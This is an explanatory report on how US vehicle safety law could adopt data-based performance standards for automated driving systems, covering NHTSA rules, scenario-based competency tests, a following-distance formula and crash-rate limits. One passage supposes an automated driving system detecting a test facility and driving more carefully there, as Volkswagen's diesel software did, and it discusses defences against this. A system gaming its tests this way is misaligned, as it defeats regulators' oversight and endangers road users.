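# Data-based safety performance standards for automated driving systems and how US vehicle safety law could adopt them

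## How US vehicle safety rules work and what a data-based standard would add

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, within set conditions, without a supervising human. Paid robotaxi services in several American cities already use these systems. Federal rules cover the cars' brakes, lamps and seat belts in detail, but as of late 2026 no federal safety standard covers how the ADS itself drives. One way to fill that gap is a data-based standard, a requirement whose test content, pass mark or proof of compliance comes from records of real driving, such as crash reports and mileage logs. Whether such a standard could work depends a good deal on American vehicle law, which differs from most other countries' laws in who checks a car and when.

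### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The usual terms for driving automation are the levels defined by SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers), which run from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the human is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the example of a car that combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a preset distance to the car ahead. At Level 3 the system drives by itself in certain places or traffic conditions, and the human must take over when it reaches their limits. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need a human to take over. When it meets something it cannot handle, it carries out a "minimal risk maneuver", such as pulling over safely (Owens, *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous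 Vehicles*, 2025). James Owens is a former acting head of the federal vehicle regulator and now the chief legal officer of Nuro, an ADS developer, so he knows the regulatory system well and has a stake in it. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself anywhere, but nobody has deployed one.

An ADS begins at Level 3. Everything below that is driver assistance, however much of the steering the car does.

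Every ADS now on the road has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and times its developer designed it for. One system's ODD might be a single city's streets in dry weather at speeds below 45 miles per hour, and another's might be desert freeways. These differences complicate any single national standard, because a good crash record in one ODD is weak evidence of safety in another, and a test that suits one system may be irrelevant to another.

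The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, divides the work of an ADS into four functions (NHTSA, 2020). Sensing takes in information about the surroundings, perception detects and classifies what is there, planning decides how to respond, and control carries out the plan through the steering, brakes and motor. Existing federal standards deal mostly with the machinery used for control.

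### From standard to recall

Until 1966, the states regulated both drivers and vehicles. The Safety Act of that year authorized the federal government to issue Federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS), minimum performance requirements that new vehicles must meet before sale. Each standard covers one aspect of the vehicle, such as braking or side-impact protection, and the Act requires it to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms.

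Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet every applicable standard and then sell them without NHTSA's approval, an arrangement known as self-certification. A company that certifies a car wrongly may face civil penalties unless it exercised reasonable care. Where no standard covers a technology, a manufacturer can usually sell it without asking permission. Owens points out that electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking both reached customers this way, long before any rule required them.

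An ADS enters the market by the same route. A company can add sensors and software to an ordinary certified car. As long as the company does not disable the car's existing safety features, no federal standard prevents the car from being used on public roads, however poorly it drives. State law may restrict its use. California, for instance, requires developers to obtain a series of permits, from testing with a human driver aboard to commercial service without one.

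Federal regulators deal with bad driving after it happens. NHTSA can investigate any aspect of a vehicle's performance that may pose an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers it, and it requires manufacturers to recall defective vehicles and repair them for free. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. But a recall can happen only after a hazard has appeared, and "unreasonable risk" is a judgement with no numerical threshold, so a developer cannot test against it in advance.

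NHTSA has used the same enforcement power to gather data. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. Owens warns that the published reports can mislead because most readers can't easily compare them with human drivers' crash records.

A company whose vehicle cannot meet an existing standard, typically because it has no steering wheel or pedals, needs an exemption. NHTSA once proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, that would have offered possible exemptions to companies that accepted reporting and public disclosure. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the reasons: industry groups had said the reporting burden outweighed the benefit, and the agency came to expect "sparse participation". The National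 Safety Council had wanted the programme to be compulsory. The withdrawal suggests that a regulator who wants detailed driving data from every developer will probably have to require it.

Most other countries use type approval, under which a government authority must approve a new type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and often before it is tested on the road. Germany issued rules for approving automated vehicles in 2022, and the European Union followed shortly after. When Owens wrote in June 2025, a United Nations body whose rules many countries adopt was aiming to finish an ADS regulation in 2026. He thinks the American system is faster for early experiments but expects its advantage to shrink once foreign authorities can give developers a definite list of requirements.

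An authority that grants approvals can ask for more evidence if a manufacturer hasn't provided enough. Under self-certification, no authority reviews the evidence before sale, so the manufacturer must decide alone whether its vehicle complies. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Bloomberg that under an objective standard a manufacturer can "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". That certainty is hard to achieve with a data-based standard because traffic data is messy.

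### What a standard looks like: brakes

The parking brake rule in FMVSS 135, the brake standard for cars and other light vehicles, has three parts that recur throughout this subject. The requirement is that the parking brake hold the vehicle still. The test procedure puts the vehicle on a 20 per cent slope, facing uphill and then downhill. The pass mark, the measured value that separates compliance from failure, is five minutes.

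Stopping tests follow the same plan in more detail. The eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, the government's online text of the rule, specifies an air temperature between 0 and 40 °C, wind of no more than 5 metres per second, a lane 3.5 metres wide, a slope of at most 1 per cent in the direction of travel and a road surface with a stated grip. Where the text gives a range, the vehicle must pass at every point in it, so passing only in mild weather is not enough. NHTSA's laboratory manual for the standard, *Light Vehicle Brake Systems* (2005), runs to more than 130 pages. This detail is meant to make the tests repeatable, so that two laboratories testing the same car get the same result.

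FMVSS 135 measures stopping distance from the moment someone applies force to the brake control until the vehicle stops. The standard doesn't cover what happens before that, such as noticing a child at the kerb and deciding to brake, so a driverless car could pass every test and still fail to brake for the child. This limit was sensible in 1995, when NHTSA first published the rule, because the manufacturer supplied the brakes and left the decision to use them to the driver. With an ADS, the manufacturer or its software supplier is responsible for both.

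One existing standard, FMVSS 127, comes closer to regulating driving behaviour. Issued by NHTSA in 2024, it requires automatic emergency braking, so it covers whether a car responds to a hazard as well as how quickly it can stop. It grew out of draft test procedures that the agency published in 2019. The title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* indicates that the agency has since moved to delay the compliance deadline. Emergency braking is still only one function that backs up a human driver, whereas an ADS has to handle the entire trip.

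In 2020, NHTSA explained why no equivalent standard existed for the entire trip. A new standard typically needs substantial engineering research, then an objective metric, then a minimum level on that metric. NHTSA thought it might be premature to attempt this for an ADS, because a rule based on the wrong metric could constrain the wrong things, miss the important ones and give the public false confidence. It also outlined the likely legal form, an "if-equipped" standard, which would not require anyone to install an ADS but would apply to any vehicle that had one.

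### What the recent amendments change

NHTSA's new rules for driverless cars have not closed the gap. The agency's researchers evaluated 81 standards to see how each applies to unconventional vehicle designs, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*. The amendments so far remove or adapt requirements that assume a human driver.

NHTSA made the largest change in March 2022, when it revised 13 standards on protecting people in a crash. The new text is more than 15,000 words long, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. Among other things, the rule removed vehicles that carry no occupants from the occupant protection standards and defined "manually operated driving controls", a term the later proposals rely on.

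Five proposals followed in 2026. In March NHTSA proposed to drop the gear display in vehicles without manual controls. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) explains that the display exists to stop a driver from choosing the wrong gear, and these vehicles have no driver. A companion proposal would exempt the same vehicles from the standards for windscreen wipers and defrosters. National Law Review's *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026) covers an April proposal on tyre placards. The agency issued a proposal on brake pedals in June and announced one on lighting on 23 October. Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026) reports that the lighting proposal includes cyan lamps for vehicles with an ADS.

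Of all these, only the 2022 rule appears to have become final. The Congressional Research Service counted one final rule on automated vehicles in March 2026. The official text of FMVSS 135 still required a foot control for the service brakes on 10 August, and NHTSA had by then extended the comment period on its brake proposal by 30 days. (NHTSA did publish 14 final rules on 3 June 2026, but according to Inside Global Tech (2026) those cleared obsolete text out of the regulations. They are not the ADS amendments.)

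The brake proposal shows the limits of this kind of amendment. It would keep the present stopping distances but, for a vehicle without a pedal, measure them from when the ADS sends its electronic command to brake, which NHTSA considers equivalent to a foot on the pedal. Measurement would therefore still start after the decision to brake. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, the agency acknowledges that the amendment leaves open whether an ADS brakes when the traffic around it calls for braking. That question belongs to a separate standard on ADS performance, which NHTSA has begun to develop.

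### Where driving data can enter a standard

Records of real driving could contribute to such a standard at four points. Waymo's recall makes work zones a useful example. Passing a work zone safely is a behavioural competency, meaning a driving task that an ADS should perform reliably.

Data can help NHTSA choose the test situations. Crash reports and recordings of ordinary traffic would show which layouts of cones, barriers and flaggers are common and which cause trouble, and the agency could build its test track accordingly. Owens wants the agency to develop representative traffic scenarios covering most of what an ADS is likely to encounter, along with a programme for developers to share facts about the unusual scenes they come across. Such a standard could look quite traditional, because the data would be used before the rule was drafted and the test itself could be as repeatable as a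 brake test.

A regulator could also use recordings of human drivers to set the pass mark. If the test measures a car's speed as it passes a road worker, the recordings would give the range of speeds that people choose, and the regulator could base its limit on that range. It would still have to decide which drivers to use as the benchmark and justify that choice. An ADS that drives like an average person would pass if the limit were the average speed, but fail if the limit were drawn from the most careful tenth of drivers.

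A bolder step is to let driving data prove compliance. Instead of relying on a staged test, the regulator would look at the fleet's record on public roads, for example its crashes divided by its exposure, usually measured in miles travelled. This measures the outcome that people care about, and a developer cannot tune its software to a known test course. However, it fits awkwardly with self-certification, because the manufacturer must certify before sale but the record exists only once a fleet has been driving for some time. Developers also keep changing their software, so part of the record may belong to a version that is no longer on the road.

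Finally, data can trigger revisions to a standard. Waymo's recall placed no duty on any other company. Under a standard with a revision mechanism, a failure in one fleet could lead to a requirement for all fleets. The difficulty is that rulemaking is slow. The emergency braking rule took five years to go from draft test procedures to a standard, and the foot-pedal requirement has been in place since 1995.

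A regulator could adopt any one of these uses without the others, and the four main proposals for an ADS standard combine them differently. Under standard driving tests, NHTSA would draw situations from traffic data and require every ADS to meet a fixed pass mark on those within its ODD. A crash-rate limit would require a fleet's crashes per mile to stay below a stated fraction of a human benchmark. An audited safety argument would require each developer to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and submit it for independent examination. Under rules revised after crashes, companies would report problems on the road, and NHTSA would respond by ordering recalls and rewriting its requirements.

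## The case for standard driving tests built from traffic data

Standard driving tests would require less change to American vehicle law than the other three proposals. NHTSA would set a test for a freeway merge much as it does for a parking brake on a slope, and manufacturers would still certify their own vehicles. Owens, writing in a personal capacity, developed this view in detail in June 2025. He thinks the job is "more conventional and simpler than has been conceived", and NHTSA has since begun work on something similar.

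### From common situations to a final rule

Owens begins with his representative scenarios, the common traffic situations that any acceptable ADS must handle. Examples include keeping in lane, obeying signals, turning across oncoming traffic and responding to emergency vehicles. He models this approach on FMVSS 135, which has more than 20 brake test procedures. He writes that no reasonable person would think these procedures cover most real-world braking. They do cover the common cases, and he proposes that NHTSA do the same for driving.

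Crash records can help identify situations to test. They show where people drive badly, for instance by running into a stopped car while looking at a phone, and Owens wants an ADS to do better than people in those situations. He also wants tests of things people almost always get right, such as an ordinary turn at a quiet junction, because a computer may fail at them. The goal for these tests is human-level safety. Crash records won't reveal many of these situations, so NHTSA would need recordings of ordinary traffic or advice from people who already examine drivers. Owens suggests an "AV Driver's License", a core set of simple tests, and wants NHTSA to ask the states for help because they know about licensing.

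The comparison with a driving licence test is only partly reassuring. An examiner who watches a teenager make three left turns can infer a good deal about the teenager's left turns in general, but software that handles one junction may fail at the next because the lane markings are worn. An ADS would therefore have to pass a much more varied test than a person before an examiner could draw the same conclusion.

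Once NHTSA has a draft list of situations, it would publish the list for comment. It would then work with researchers and companies on test procedures that each isolate one aspect of driving, and publish those for comment too. Next, it would use the procedures in research to determine what level of performance to require. After that, it would propose a rule, take comments again and issue the final standard. Owens expects this process to take about a decade for the first batch of tests, with further batches to follow.

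He argues that most of the safety benefit would arrive sooner, because developers would tune their systems to the draft tests. When NHTSA finalized its rules on electronic stability control and rear-view displays, most new vehicles already complied, which is fair evidence that carmakers watch the agency's drafts. The evidence is weaker for an ADS, because a carmaker could buy a rear-view camera from a supplier, while a developer whose system fails a draft test on left turns has to work out what is wrong with its own software.

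In the meantime, Owens proposes a voluntary national demonstration programme. Developers would give NHTSA data from roads and test tracks, which the agency would use to design its tests. In return, they could operate in every state under one set of rules. Owens believes developers need uniform rules far more than they need exemptions, so his offer might attract companies that balked at the abandoned AV STEP programme. His plan would also override state laws aimed at automated vehicles, and some states would probably fight that.

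### NHTSA's planned rule

NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it was starting a rulemaking on ADS performance. It expects the rulemaking to produce one or more FMVSS, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). OMB, the White House budget office, lists the project in its agenda of planned rules as "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (reference number RIN 2127-AM99). The agenda gives October 2026 as the date for an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a preliminary document in which an agency asks the public questions before it drafts a rule. NHTSA does not appear to have published the notice by early December.

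The agenda entry indicates that NHTSA will ask for comments on how to assess the safety of vehicles with an ADS. The agency expects to identify behavioural competencies and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", taking into account where the ADS would be the sole driver. So far, this approach is very close to Owens's plan.

For each competency, NHTSA also intends to choose metrics that predict safety outcomes and metrics that track them. Tracking would require data from the road, whereas a brake test requires no monitoring after the car passes. The agency could use the road data to check whether its tests predict real crashes or, more ambitiously, to hold manufacturers to a safety result. NHTSA doesn't specify in the entry which use it intends.

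This would be the agency's second attempt. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), also an advance notice, sought comments on how to define and assess ADS safety objectively, but six years later there is still no standard.

The reasons to expect one are better this time. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, a speech given on 30 July 2026, Morrison said that NHTSA had begun developing competency tests and had invited companies to its research centre in Ohio to take part. He also announced a consortium with SAE called ASCEND, whose top priority is ADS competency. It is due to produce competency standards within a year, in time to support the rulemaking, and to finish all its work within three years. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes a three-year, $5 million federally funded project starting on 30 July, and Holland & Knight (2026)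 identify the partner as SAE's consortia arm. The sum is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Owens says private investors have put into the technology. In September, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* listed "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" among the strategy's aims.

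Carmakers seem to prefer this approach to at least one alternative, the requirement in the draft United Nations regulation on ADS that a system drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' trade group, objected that nobody had defined that driver or explained how to show that a system drives as well, and recommended objective, scenario-based metrics. The United States voted for the regulation in June 2026, but Morrison considers it not specific enough to serve as an FMVSS.

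Developers have been more cautious about how much a competency test can prove. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), which is affiliated with SAE, has published a best practice for evaluating behavioural competencies. It describes the results as a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further assessment, to go into the manufacturer's wider case for safety. A federal pass mark would give the results a larger role.

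### Automatic emergency braking as a precedent

Officials hope to finalize the new requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal, which is much faster than the decade Owens estimates. FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking standard, is the closest comparison for judging which timeline is right, because NHTSA took it through most of the same steps.

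Rear-end crashes are common and similar to one another, so they suit a standard test. Owens cites a continuing study of crash data, funded by NHTSA and run with carmakers, in which cars with both forward collision warning and automatic braking were significantly less likely to strike the vehicle ahead. A warning alone made only a small difference. After the draft tests of 2019, NHTSA proposed the rule in June 2023 and issued it in spring 2024.

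The resulting tests are much like the ones Owens wants for an ADS. In one, a car follows another at 50 or 80 km/h, with any gap from 12 to 40 metres, and the car in front brakes at any rate from 0.3 to 0.5 g. The car behind passes the test if it doesn't touch the one ahead. Other tests use pedestrian dummies, in daylight and in the dark.

The formal rulemaking, from proposal to final rule, took less than a year. Preparing the tests took much longer, and so will compliance. Carmakers originally had until September 2029, and the two-year extension moves the deadline to 2031. This one function will have taken about 12 years to go from draft tests to a binding requirement.

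On this record, a final ADS rule by January 2029 is possible if the SAE consortium delivers on time and the first batch of tests is small. That would still be fast. Congress had ordered the emergency braking rule, whereas OMB lists no legal deadline for the ADS rule. Once the ADS rule is final, companies may need less time to comply with it than with the braking rule. The braking rule applies to nearly every new car, including models that needed new hardware. An ADS standard would at first apply only to a few companies that update their software frequently.

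### Certifying an ADS for particular conditions

No single set of tests would suit both a freeway truck and a city robotaxi, so Owens would have NHTSA define a list of operational design domains (ODDs). Some would describe the environment, such as dry weather, rain, daylight or darkness, and others the type of road, such as urban streets or highways. The manufacturer would choose the ODDs its vehicle is built for and certify that it passes the tests for each, so a highway-only vehicle would not be tested on roundabouts or in school zones.

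The number of tests grows quickly under this scheme. Owens suggests running the intersection tests by day and night and in dry weather, rain, fog and snow, which makes eight versions of each test. But most of the burden would fall on companies that claim their vehicles can drive almost anywhere, which seems right.

Certificates would also have to change after sale. A manufacturer now attaches a label to the door frame once, which suits a car whose abilities stay the same. Under Owens's plan, a company could sell a car certified for dry weather, improve the software, certify that the car also passes the rain tests, and post a new digital certificate online. He proposes that NHTSA interpret the existing ban on disabling safety features to cover ODD limits, so that a company would break the law if it extended a car's ODD without a new certificate.

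The tests fall into two groups. "Core dynamic" tests take place on empty roads and check whether the vehicle can keep its lane, follow curves, obey signs and lights, use ramps, and cope with faded paint, cones and railway crossings. "Multiple agent" tests add other road users to the same settings, such as a child dummy crossing in the school zone, a cyclist coming up in the bike lane, or a large dummy animal emerging from behind a roadside object. Starting with empty roads helps to explain failures, because if a vehicle goes wrong at a crowded junction, an examiner can't easily tell whether it failed to handle the junction or the traffic.

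NHTSA would also need somewhere to run the tests, since many systems work only in places their developers have mapped. Owens would let test facilities declare which weather and light conditions they can reproduce. Manufacturers would then name suitable facilities and map them in advance.

Developers may design a system around a published test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while it lasted. Owens's answer to this danger is an existing regulation, 49 CFR 571.4. Where a standard allows "any" value in a range, as the brake standard does for temperature, the regulation lets NHTSA choose which value to test. The emergency braking standard relies on this for its 12-to-40-metre gap. An intersection test could likewise allow three or four arms and many positions for other vehicles. Tests could also be combined, for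 example by adding a pedestrian to an intersection test. A developer could not prepare a system for each combination separately, so the easiest way to pass would be to build one that handles intersections.

This deals well with memorization but less well with detection, the method Volkswagen used. A system could detect that it is at a test facility and drive more carefully there without identifying the coming test, and Owens's plan has the manufacturer map the facility beforehand. As a supplement, he suggests a better defence against detection. NHTSA could take a vehicle to a public road inside its ODD, have the local authorities close the street for a few minutes or hours, and run the test there. The agency would have little control over the weather, so it could use such visits only as a check on the track results.

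### A following-distance test in numbers

Following distance shows how driving data could set a pass mark, because the measurement itself is simple: the number of metres between two bumpers. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driving automation, proposed a formula in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It belongs to a larger set of rules that they named Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The formula gives the smallest gap at which the rear car can still avoid a collision if the front car suddenly brakes:

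$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula assumes the worst about that interval, namely that the rear car is still accelerating at a rate $a$. After it, the rear car brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. (If $d$ comes out negative, the required gap is zero.)

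Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². These values are illustrative, though 5 m/s² is cautious for a modern car, because FMVSS 135 requires a stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s².

The rear car travels 21 metres before it starts to brake and another 48.4 metres while stopping. The front car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore 21 + 48.4 − 25 = 44.4 metres, or about 2.2 seconds of driving, slightly more than the two-second rule many driving instructors teach.

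A track test could follow directly. The ADS drives behind another car at 20 metres per second while instruments record the gap, and it fails if the gap drops below 44.4 metres. Two laboratories should get the same answer. All the judgement has gone into the inputs, and the result is quite sensitive to them:

| Response time (s) | Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
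|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 8 | 44.4 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 6 | 36.1 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 29.4 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 8 | 60.2 |

Records of human driving can show how often drivers brake at different rates, but someone still has to decide how much of that range a standard should cover. Suppose recordings of emergency stops showed one driver in ten braking harder than 6 m/s² and one in a hundred braking harder than 8 m/s². To make an ADS ready for all but the hardest tenth of stops, NHTSA would use 6 m/s² and require 36 metres. To cover all but the hardest hundredth, it would use 8 m/s² and require 44 metres.

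Response time is harder to set, because the formula uses the response time of the rear car, which is now driven by an automated system. NHTSA could use the reaction time of a typical attentive person, such as 1 second, but an ADS that responds in half a second would then have to leave 15 metres more than it physically needs. The agency could instead base each system's required gap on its measured response time, which would reward quick systems but give every model a different passing threshold.

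Settling these doubts by always choosing the longer gap would be a mistake. On a busy road, other drivers move into a 60-metre space, and each time they do, the ADS is below its minimum distance until it drops back. The standard would need a grace period after each cut-in, which NHTSA could also set from recordings by measuring how long careful drivers take to restore their distance.

The engineering body IEEE addressed the inputs to models like this one in a standard drafted under the name P2846. Vincent (2021) discussed it among the performance standards in a proposed federal framework, along with how NHTSA might adopt an industry consensus standard. The finished document identifies the assumptions a safety model should make about other road users but doesn't set their numerical values, so NHTSA would still have to collect the data and choose them.

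### The Michigan assessment

A group at the University of Michigan has built a small version of such a test library and tested an ADS with it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that an outside examiner can run without seeing the system's code. The Behavioral Competency Test presents set situations, rather like a driving licence test. The Driving Intelligence Test runs the ADS on whole trips through simulated traffic to estimate how often it would crash.

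The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the details and results. The group chose 14 competencies for city driving. These cover crash types that made up 63.3 per cent of all crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021.

Their cut-in test shows how recorded traffic can be turned into test cases. They described each cut-in by two numbers, the gap and the difference in speed when another car begins to move into the lane. To learn how often each combination occurs, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of traffic recordings. For each combination they calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision and compared it with how hard real drivers braked in the recorded cut-ins. A case is medium risk if it requires braking that only 1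 to 10 per cent of drivers reached, and high risk if fewer than 1 per cent did. They left out trivial cases and any that required harder braking than the recordings contained. From the rest they drew 36 cases, sampling the high-risk ones most densely.

An ADS passes the test if it avoids a collision, so the human data determines how difficult the test is. The recordings show how hard people chose to brake in ordinary traffic, and few of them can have needed to brake as hard as possible. Because the test treats anything beyond the recorded range as infeasible, it may not require an ADS to handle situations in which a fast-reacting machine could avoid a collision.

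Liu and colleagues tried the method on Autoware.Universe, a free, open-source Level 4 system, in a simulated copy of the university's Mcity test track. The ODD was undemanding, limited to urban roads with a 30 mph limit in daylight and fair weather. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. It collided in 79 per cent of trials when a pedestrian or other unprotected road user crossed outside a crosswalk, and in 71 per cent when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. A single collision is enough to fail a competency, so Autoware also failed the unprotected left turn, where fewer than 3 per cent of trials ended in a collision.

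A bad system can still pass by luck, even though the rule sounds strict. Liu and colleagues ran each case three times, since modern systems don't always respond to the same situation in the same way. A system with a one-in-ten chance of crashing in a given case would complete three runs without crashing 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ = 0.73). A federal test would need either many more runs or some allowance for luck, but an allowance for luck would make it harder for manufacturers to know for certain whether their vehicles comply.

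A no-collision rule also fails to penalize overly cautious driving. Autoware drove too cautiously in most of the competencies it passed, and it overreacted to 81 per cent of cut-ins. Sudden hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Liu and colleagues recorded how aggressive or conservative each response was, but a system can pass no matter how cautiously it drives. NHTSA may want to do more. Morrison mentioned repeatable measures of good driving under normal conditions as a possible later project for the SAE consortium.

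The Driving Intelligence Test tackles a different problem. Crashes are so rare that simulating ordinary traffic and waiting for them would take far too long, even on a computer. Liu and colleagues therefore make the simulated drivers behave dangerously much more often than real ones, and correct for it afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability of some sequence of events $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, each crash counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a crash:

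$$\text{estimated crash rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a certain dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles on real roads, and the simulator stages it once every 10 miles. Each resulting crash then counts as one-thousandth of a crash. If the ADS crashes five times in 1,000 simulated miles, its estimated rate is five crashes per million miles. An ordinary simulation would have needed about a million miles to produce those five crashes.

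Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the human rate of 3 per million miles that Liu and colleagues use. They acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result is not a measure of how safe robotaxis are. It does show that the method can identify a bad driver. The trial also revealed a previously unknown fault that made the vehicle stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, which the developers fixed. A regulator would mostly need to distinguish systems slightly worse than people from those slightly better. That is harder, and the Autoware trial provides little evidence about whether the method is precise enough to do it.

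The estimated crash rate depends on the accuracy of $p(x)$. If the dangerous cut-in happens twice as often as the traffic model implies, the true crash rate from cut-ins is twice the estimate. Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against Michigan crash data and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality, and a similar mix of crash types. This is a good match, but it covers only human drivers among other human drivers. People may drive differently around a car that brakes at every cut-in, and records made before such cars were common cannot show how.

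The group also ran a few physical tests at Mcity, intended only to show that the method works on a real track. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed both competencies they tried, one involving a vehicle and one a vulnerable road user. Showing this matters for a federal standard because the competency test could fit into Owens's plan with few changes. NHTSA would have to do more for the simulated test, which needs an official traffic model and some way to connect every manufacturer's software to it.

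### What common situations leave out

Owens accepts that a test library built from common situations will leave out rare ones, such as a parade or a mattress falling off a truck. He argues that safety standards have always dealt with typical cases and that NHTSA has handled unusual ones through investigations and recalls. He would keep that division for ADS and add a shared library of rare events to help developers learn from one another.

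There is some evidence that common cases deserve priority. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A high share is to be expected, since most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so recent failures are better evidence. In 2026, robotaxis had trouble with construction zones, school buses and emergency scenes, all of which are common. Owens's list of proposed tests, written a year earlier, already included traffic cones, active school zones and emergency vehicles.

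His analogy with brakes is less convincing for rare events. When an ordinary car brakes in conditions that no test covered, a driver is there to notice and compensate. In a driverless car, no one is there to compensate when the driving system itself meets untested conditions. A large fleet also meets rare events far more often than one driver does. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a one-in-ten-million-mile event about once in 800 years. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would meet it about ten times a year, and every car running the same software would be likely to make the same mistake until the company fixed it.

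## The case for a crash-rate limit set against human drivers

A fleet that drives enough to meet rare events several times a year also builds up a crash record, and a crash-rate limit would judge the fleet by that record. NHTSA would not have to guess which situations matter, since an injury would count the same in any situation. Developers could use whatever sensors and software they liked as long as the rate stayed low enough. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) reports that German law already requires test cases that can provide evidence that an automated vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. That wording does not specify how much safer, and it concerns tests rather than a record on the road.

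### Geistfeld's factor of two

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed a specific margin in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). When a person was driving, a court hearing a crash lawsuit asks what that person did wrong. Geistfeld thinks this makes little sense for an ADS, because one operating system drives every car in the fleet. He would have courts look at the fleet's overall performance instead. According to a summary of his argument in NYU Law's *Rules of the Road*, the manufacturer may avoid liability if the data show that the fleet performs at least twice as safely as conventional vehicles.

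The data Pankey (2023) has in mind in *Where Tech Meets Tort* come from testing before sale, and a manufacturer could use them only against the claim that its driving software had an unsafe design. Pankey writes that the manufacturer would still have to answer for other problems, including broken hardware, programming errors, most hacking, poor warnings and a design that favours customers over bystanders.

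States differ in how they decide whether a design is defective, so Geistfeld wants NHTSA to turn these duties into federal rules. A rule on premarket testing would specify the road conditions, mileage and metrics. Pankey explains that he would supplement it with compulsory software updates after sale. A separate rule would require warnings to buyers, including the vehicle's risk-adjusted annual insurance premium. An insurer would set one premium for the whole fleet, so buyers would see the expected crash costs as a price.

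Geistfeld's proposal is close to a crash-rate limit but differs in two ways. He treats a factor of two as enough to satisfy the manufacturer's design duty, but that is not necessarily the minimum the law could accept. He also relies on evidence from before sale, whereas a crash-rate limit would keep applying to cars in service.

Geistfeld followed the 2017 article with *The Regulatory Sweet Spot for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). He discussed the "sweet spot" on Tucker Ellis' podcast *How Novel is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2019), whose notes describe his approach to liability and regulation as performance-based. The factor of two and a warning against requiring too much both come from the 2017 article. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) cites Geistfeld's view that overly strict standards would be "self-defeating" because they would delay a technology that saves lives.

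### The cost of waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a policy research organization, estimated how such a delay would affect road deaths. Their report, *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, compares allowing automated vehicles on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

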